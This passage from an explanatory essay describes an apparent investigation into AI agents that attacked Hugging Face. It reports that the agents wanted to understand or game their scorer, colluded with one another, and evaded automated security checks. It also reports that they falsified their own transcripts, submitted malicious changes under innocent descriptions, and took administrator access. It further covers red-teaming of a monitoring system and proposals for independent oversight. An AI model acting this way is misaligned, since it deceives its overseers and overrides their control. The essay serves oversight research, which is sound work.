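| A solution, or records of other attempts at the tasks | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
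| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

These figures revise the earlier account more than they refute it, since 89 of the 100 also wanted solutions or records of other attempts. The difference is clearer in the agents' main motives. The AI labelled the main motive as understanding the scorer for about 60% of them, and as finding solutions or records for about 30%. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check the labels carefully, and they note that the two motives were often hard to separate. For example, an agent might want another agent's transcript to copy its answer or to learn how the scorer had treated it.

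The sample also leaves out the agents that started the search. The agent that set up the message board first became interested in Hugging Face because the site held a restricted dataset of another model's attempts at similar tasks. Most of the 100 joined after another agent had found a way in, so they may have had different reasons.

More surprisingly, many agents helped one another. They shared discoveries that weren't useful for their own tasks, and some ran experiments that risked ending their own runs. One agent with a very large remaining budget agreed to finish early so that others could learn about the scorer. These agents seem to have had a goal beyond their assigned tasks, which Anthropic did not find in its own incidents.

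There are less dramatic explanations for why the agents volunteered. Many of them believed they had already ruined their chance of a passing mark, so they had little to lose, and other agents pressured them. An OpenAI researcher also told the investigators that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases. The agents may have continued to do so in a setting where nobody wanted them to. Testing this explanation would require training records, which the investigators had no access to.

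### Concealment and falsified records

The investigators found that the agents often reasoned about how to evade automated security checks at both Hugging Face and OpenAI. Usually an agent was only trying to get past a check that blocked its next step, and had no broader plan to stay hidden. Still, this reasoning weakens the argument that the agents wanted to fool only the scorer, which bears on whether California's SB 53 covered the attack.

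The agents rarely reasoned about deceiving humans, and the examples were fairly weak. In the strongest ones, agents gave harmless-sounding descriptions to malicious files or changes that they submitted to Hugging Face. At least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their own transcripts. Whenever the investigators saw an agent explain why, its purpose was to trick the scorer.

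Agents falsified some of the recorded actions in about 7% of the transcripts. The cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but better falsification would have been harder to detect. If an agent could interfere with the system that produced a transcript, investigators therefore need to compare the transcript with records the agent did not control, such as a victim's server logs.

Agents had altered the actions in these transcripts. Investigators would normally trust a record of actions over a model's description of its aims, but here the written reasoning seems to have been less affected. A search for agents that considered manipulating their reasoning to fool the scorer found none, and at least one agent assumed that nobody was recording its thoughts. These findings do not show how far written reasoning reflects what drives a model.

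### Checking whether the transcripts were complete

The planned investigation lasted two days. OpenAI first supplied about 80 transcripts and later about 200 more, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators also received a copy of the board, with about 1.2 million entries, most of them file fragments. They submitted a draft saying they could not draw confident conclusions, partly because they did not know how complete the data was.

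On their second visit, in early August, the investigators found a way to measure how complete their transcripts were. They took 100 random messages from the board and searched the transcripts for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three of those to the agents that wrote them. OpenAI repeated the test with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

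OpenAI then invited the investigators back for a third visit and supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts, some of which they already had. This time the company had used a simple search for any agent that had interacted with the board. The investigators repeated their test on a new sample of 100 messages. They traced 93 to the exact action that had sent them and another six to an agent in the dataset, but could not identify the author of the remaining one.

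That is good evidence that the dataset was nearly complete. If agents missing from it had written 5% of the messages, a random sample of 100 would include at most one of their messages only about 4% of the time. Still, many transcripts had small gaps, and the investigators estimate that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

The extra transcripts changed the findings by showing the investigators, on their third visit, that agents had succeeded in falsifying records. The investigators would have missed this if they had stopped after the planned two days, even though the transcripts they had by then were unredacted.

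The test works because it compares two separate records. To hide an agent's activity, a company would have to remove both the agent's transcript and its messages on the board. OpenAI supplied both records, so the test cannot rule out deliberate deception, but it makes deception much harder than if the company handed over only a few favourable transcripts.

The test cannot rule out that agents deleted or changed messages before OpenAI copied the board on 20 July. Agents had gained administrator access to the system that held the board by the 19th. The investigators think this tampering is unlikely, because they saw agents try to delete messages but never succeed.

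### The use of an implicated model as an analyst

Many of the transcripts contained millions of tokens, far more than three people could read in six days. The investigators had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, do most of the analysis. The copies wrote well over a thousand pages, and the investigators checked what they could by hand.

One of the copies missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another described nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The copies also tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about. When an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change under an innocent description, the copy analysing it did not make clear that this was deceptive. Wijk and colleagues did not catch Sol lying, but they are not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

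Some conclusions depend on Sol's accuracy more than others. The claim that agents rarely considered alerting humans could hold even if Sol missed many cases. If Sol had recognised only one in five real cases (an invented figure), the true number would be 15 to 30 out of about 1,300 agents, which is still only 1% to 2%. The claim that agents rarely tried to deceive humans is less certain, because it depends on judging what an agent intended, and Sol's errors tended to excuse the agents. OpenAI's researchers also had the impression that deception was rare, and the company's own search for severe deception had found nothing notable so far, but neither is independent of the company.

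The investigators could have avoided the conflict by using another company's model, if OpenAI had been willing to show its transcripts to a competitor's system. They could also have used an open-weight model running on OpenAI's own computers. Using it to recheck even a sample of the transcripts could have shown whether Sol's judgments of related models were unusually lenient.

### Criticism of the investigation

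A commenter on the forum version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* was glad OpenAI had allowed the investigation but thought the team "way too small" and the scope far too narrow. The commenter asked why nobody was investigating the other times agents had compromised OpenAI's systems, including the days after 13 July, when the agents broke further into the company's infrastructure.

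The commenter also objected that the investigators could look only at 7 to 13 July, which is nearly right. The agreed period began on 26 June, but the investigators saw only one transcript from before 7 July. OpenAI justified the dates by saying that an agent first gained administrator access on 26 June and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on 13 July. Those dates suit a study of one attack better than a study of the models' dispositions, because researchers at OpenAI said that the models had been improvising message boards since at least May.

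Critics also complained that OpenAI had editorial control and that the main model was inaccessible. OpenAI told the investigators that it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted it from research access", and that even its own researchers could not use it. This is a reasonable precaution with a model that had just broken into another company, but it means that nobody outside OpenAI could rerun the model with one fact changed, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. The investigators could therefore show that agents wrote about the scorer before they attacked Hugging Face, but not that the agents would have stayed away if they had known how the scorer worked.

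Wijk and colleagues say that OpenAI's feedback led them to make corrections and to change the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. They also knew that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting investigators. They say this affected some of their judgement calls, but they stand by their conclusions.

That admission is probably more important than the redactions. The investigators described most of the important redactions, but readers cannot tell which sentences would otherwise have been harsher. Readers can still judge the substance, much of which was unwelcome to OpenAI. The finding that hundreds of agents knowingly went out of scope suggests that the investigators did not soften their conclusions.

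OpenAI's cooperation improved over time. In early August the investigators asked for a broader set of data, and OpenAI declined because assembling it would take too long. Less than two weeks later, it agreed to most of a revised request. It also let them speak to nine researchers and use its models at ten times the previous rate. Wijk and colleagues think this set an excellent precedent. But OpenAI was free to stop at any point, including after the first visit, when the investigators had seen less than a third of the relevant activity.

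### METR's proposal for a full investigation

On 28 July, the day before the agreement with OpenAI, METR had published its view of what a proper investigation should involve. According to The Decoder, METR wanted investigators to establish the scope and character of the misbehaviour, then its root cause. The August investigation answered many questions about the misbehaviour's character but none about its cause.

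| METR's question | In the OpenAI investigation? |
|---|---|
| Which models were involved, and under what conditions? | Yes |
| How did the agents' reasoning develop? | Yes |
| Did agents deceive people or collude? | Yes |
| Which safeguards were active? | Partly, since investigators could report that some were off but not assess them |
| Was the behaviour part of a broader pattern? | No |
| Would the agents have done something worse in other circumstances? | No |
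| Did particular training runs reinforce the behaviour, or did it emerge suddenly? | No |
| Would the planned countermeasures address the cause? | No |

METR also listed the access that investigators would need:

| Access | Granted by OpenAI? |
|---|---|
| Running all the models involved | Only GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for about 5% of the agents |
| Complete transcripts | Nearly, by the third visit, for 7 to 13 July |
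| Interviews with staff | Yes, with nine researchers |
| Searching the training data for similar behaviour | No |
| Retraining a model without parts of its training data | No |

The last two items could explain where a disposition came from. If a search found that agents had often cheated in training and received high scores for it, that would support the explanation that training rewarded the wrong thing, but it would still be only a correlation. Retraining a copy of the model without those examples would test whether they had made a difference, but this could be extremely expensive for a large model. METR accepts that a full investigation might take weeks or months, and suggests that narrower ones could supply basic facts sooner. The August investigation was close to this narrower kind.

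*Concrete Evaluations to Investigate the OpenAI Model That Hacked Hugging Face* proposes experiments that outside researchers could run with unrestricted access to the model. In one, they would tell the model that OpenAI's researchers were watching its progress closely, and see whether it attacked less often. If it did, that would suggest that the model knew OpenAI disapproved. If it didn't, the result would be harder to interpret, because the model might not have known that OpenAI disapproved, might not have cared, or might not have believed it was being watched.

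### METR's work at Anthropic

In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) announced that the company had signed an agreement for METR to investigate its incidents too. The arrangement helped even before METR began, because Anthropic found its fourth incident while collecting transcripts for METR.

The list of updates on METR's website on 23 November included no findings from that inquiry. This is weak evidence that METR had published none, because the list also omits its August investigation of OpenAI. For now, the explanation of Anthropic's incidents still comes from the company itself.

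METR has published a review of Anthropic's broader claims about misalignment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its argument on eight claims, including that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities and that undiscovered severe misalignment is very unlikely to pervade their behaviour. It also lists ways the argument could fail, for example if the models recognise tests more often than the company believes.

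On 20 October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's verdict in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that its models in July posed a low risk of catastrophe. They thought so mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk.

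A low risk of catastrophe therefore does not prove that a model has good intentions. A model could have the recklessness that Anthropic found in Mythos 5 and still be too weak to do catastrophic harm. If so, the same recklessness would become more dangerous as models improved.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, without examining the underlying transcripts, and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version still led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it redacted nothing.

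The terms of access have since changed. According to a Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), Anthropic announced on 15 October that it would give six METR staff almost the same access to its internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team has. It gave them company computers and a place to work, and it cannot veto the publication of their risk analysis.

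The first results appeared on 5 November and concern how much AI is speeding up AI research, not misalignment. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk was low in July, but finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR was thus willing to contradict the company that gave it access. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so other outsiders cannot see it. The company said it was removing confidential information that could help its competitors.

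METR is allowed to say that redactions were made and whether its conclusions depended on them, but readers must still take much of its judgement on trust. In October, METR saw little private evidence, and Anthropic redacted none of its review. METR saw far more in November but could publish less of the important material.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects to relying on trusted judgement in this way. She writes in a personal capacity, a month after publishing the OpenAI investigation. She thinks outside evaluators are valuable, but that it is too early to talk of auditing because researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Accountants largely agree on how to read a company's books, so an accountant can certify them without publishing every invoice. Researchers have no such agreement on what a transcript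 shows about a model's intent, so other researchers need to see the evidence and argue about it.

Companies have some reason to worry about sharing more with outside investigators. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems. It believes they reached no sensitive information, but a developer's lawyers would still cite the incident as a reason to limit access.

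### Investigators who are already inside

Investigators who arrive after an incident depend on what the company kept. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research recommends placing outside evaluators permanently inside AI developers, with access equivalent to an employee's. Apollo argues that the problem behind the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development, so testing a finished model shortly before release could not have caught it. Apollo has been taking steps to become such an evaluator and would benefit from the arrangement, but its point about timing is right. OpenAI never planned to release the main model, so a test before release would not have included it.

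Embedded evaluators could also check a company's claims about its defences. According to METR's list of updates, one of its employees and one from Redwood spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents, and reported in October that they had found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have caught the Hugging Face attack in time. That may still be true, because the agents in July mostly made little effort to hide from people, but the vulnerabilities suggest that an agent trying harder might get past the system.

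### Access that does not need the company's consent

All of these arrangements depend on the company inviting investigators in. In a July letter about the attack, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation called for a thorough investigation, supported by independent auditors, to inform further action by the US government (*AI Leaders Letter on OpenAI Hugging Face Incident*, 2026). Such an investigation could still depend on the company's cooperation unless someone had the power to compel it.

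The US Senate has such a power. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports that Senator Josh Hawley planned a subcommittee investigation and sent OpenAI 16 questions, with answers due on 1 October. Senator Richard Blumenthal had sent a separate letter with a deadline of 24 September, according to midian182's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach*. These letters were requests, which a company can answer with another account of its own. *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026) records that METR's president also testified to Hawley's subcommittee on 30 September.

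If written answers were unsatisfactory, a committee could issue a subpoena, a legal order to produce documents or testify. Commenters on the forum post *Anthropic isn’t talking in that much detail in public* discussed subpoenaing METR about the Hugging Face attack, and one asked why Congress would not go directly to OpenAI.

OpenAI would be a better target for a subpoena than METR. METR could presumably supply its drafts and the longer private report, including the quotations that OpenAI kept out of the public one. But the investigators seem to have had access to the transcripts only at OpenAI's offices, since they mention several details they could not check after leaving. Subpoenaing METR would also punish it for having been trusted with companies' secrets, and the next developer might refuse it access.

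A subpoena could compel OpenAI to hand over the full transcripts, the prompt and the training records, but outsiders might not be able to understand them. The August investigators needed help from OpenAI's staff to find out how the datasets had been put together, and their first set of transcripts was badly incomplete even though the company was cooperating. A company under legal threat might hand over everything in a form that few people could use, and its researchers would probably speak less freely with a lawyer beside them. Congressional staff could use the investigators' test for missing transcripts, but they would need technical experts to run it.

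| Route | Who decides the questions | Can investigators run the model? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invitation from the company | The company and the investigators | Only if the company agrees | The company can refuse or stop |
| Congressional subpoena | The committee | A subpoena for documents would not be enough | Few technical staff, and political priorities |
| Lawsuit or investigation by an attorney general | Lawyers | Perhaps, with a court order | Slow, and concerned mainly with liability |
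| EU AI Office | The office | Yes, for models that its powers cover | Those powers may not reach unreleased models |
| Permanent investigator created by law | The investigator | If the law provides for it | Neither the EU nor California requires such investigations |

Aviation offers a model for outside investigations of AI incidents. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane crashes whether or not the airline wants it to, and can subpoena evidence. It lets the manufacturer's engineers take part under its direction, which gives it their expertise without letting the company choose the questions. US law also bars the board's reports from lawsuits for damages, so companies have less reason to dispute the wording.

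An AI equivalent of an air accident investigator could have set its own dates for the Hugging Face investigation and covered the model's training from the start. It would need staff able to analyse millions of pages of agent reasoning, preferably without relying on the model under investigation. It would also need power over records before an accident happens, because a developer can delete its transcripts more easily than an airline can dispose of a crashed plane.
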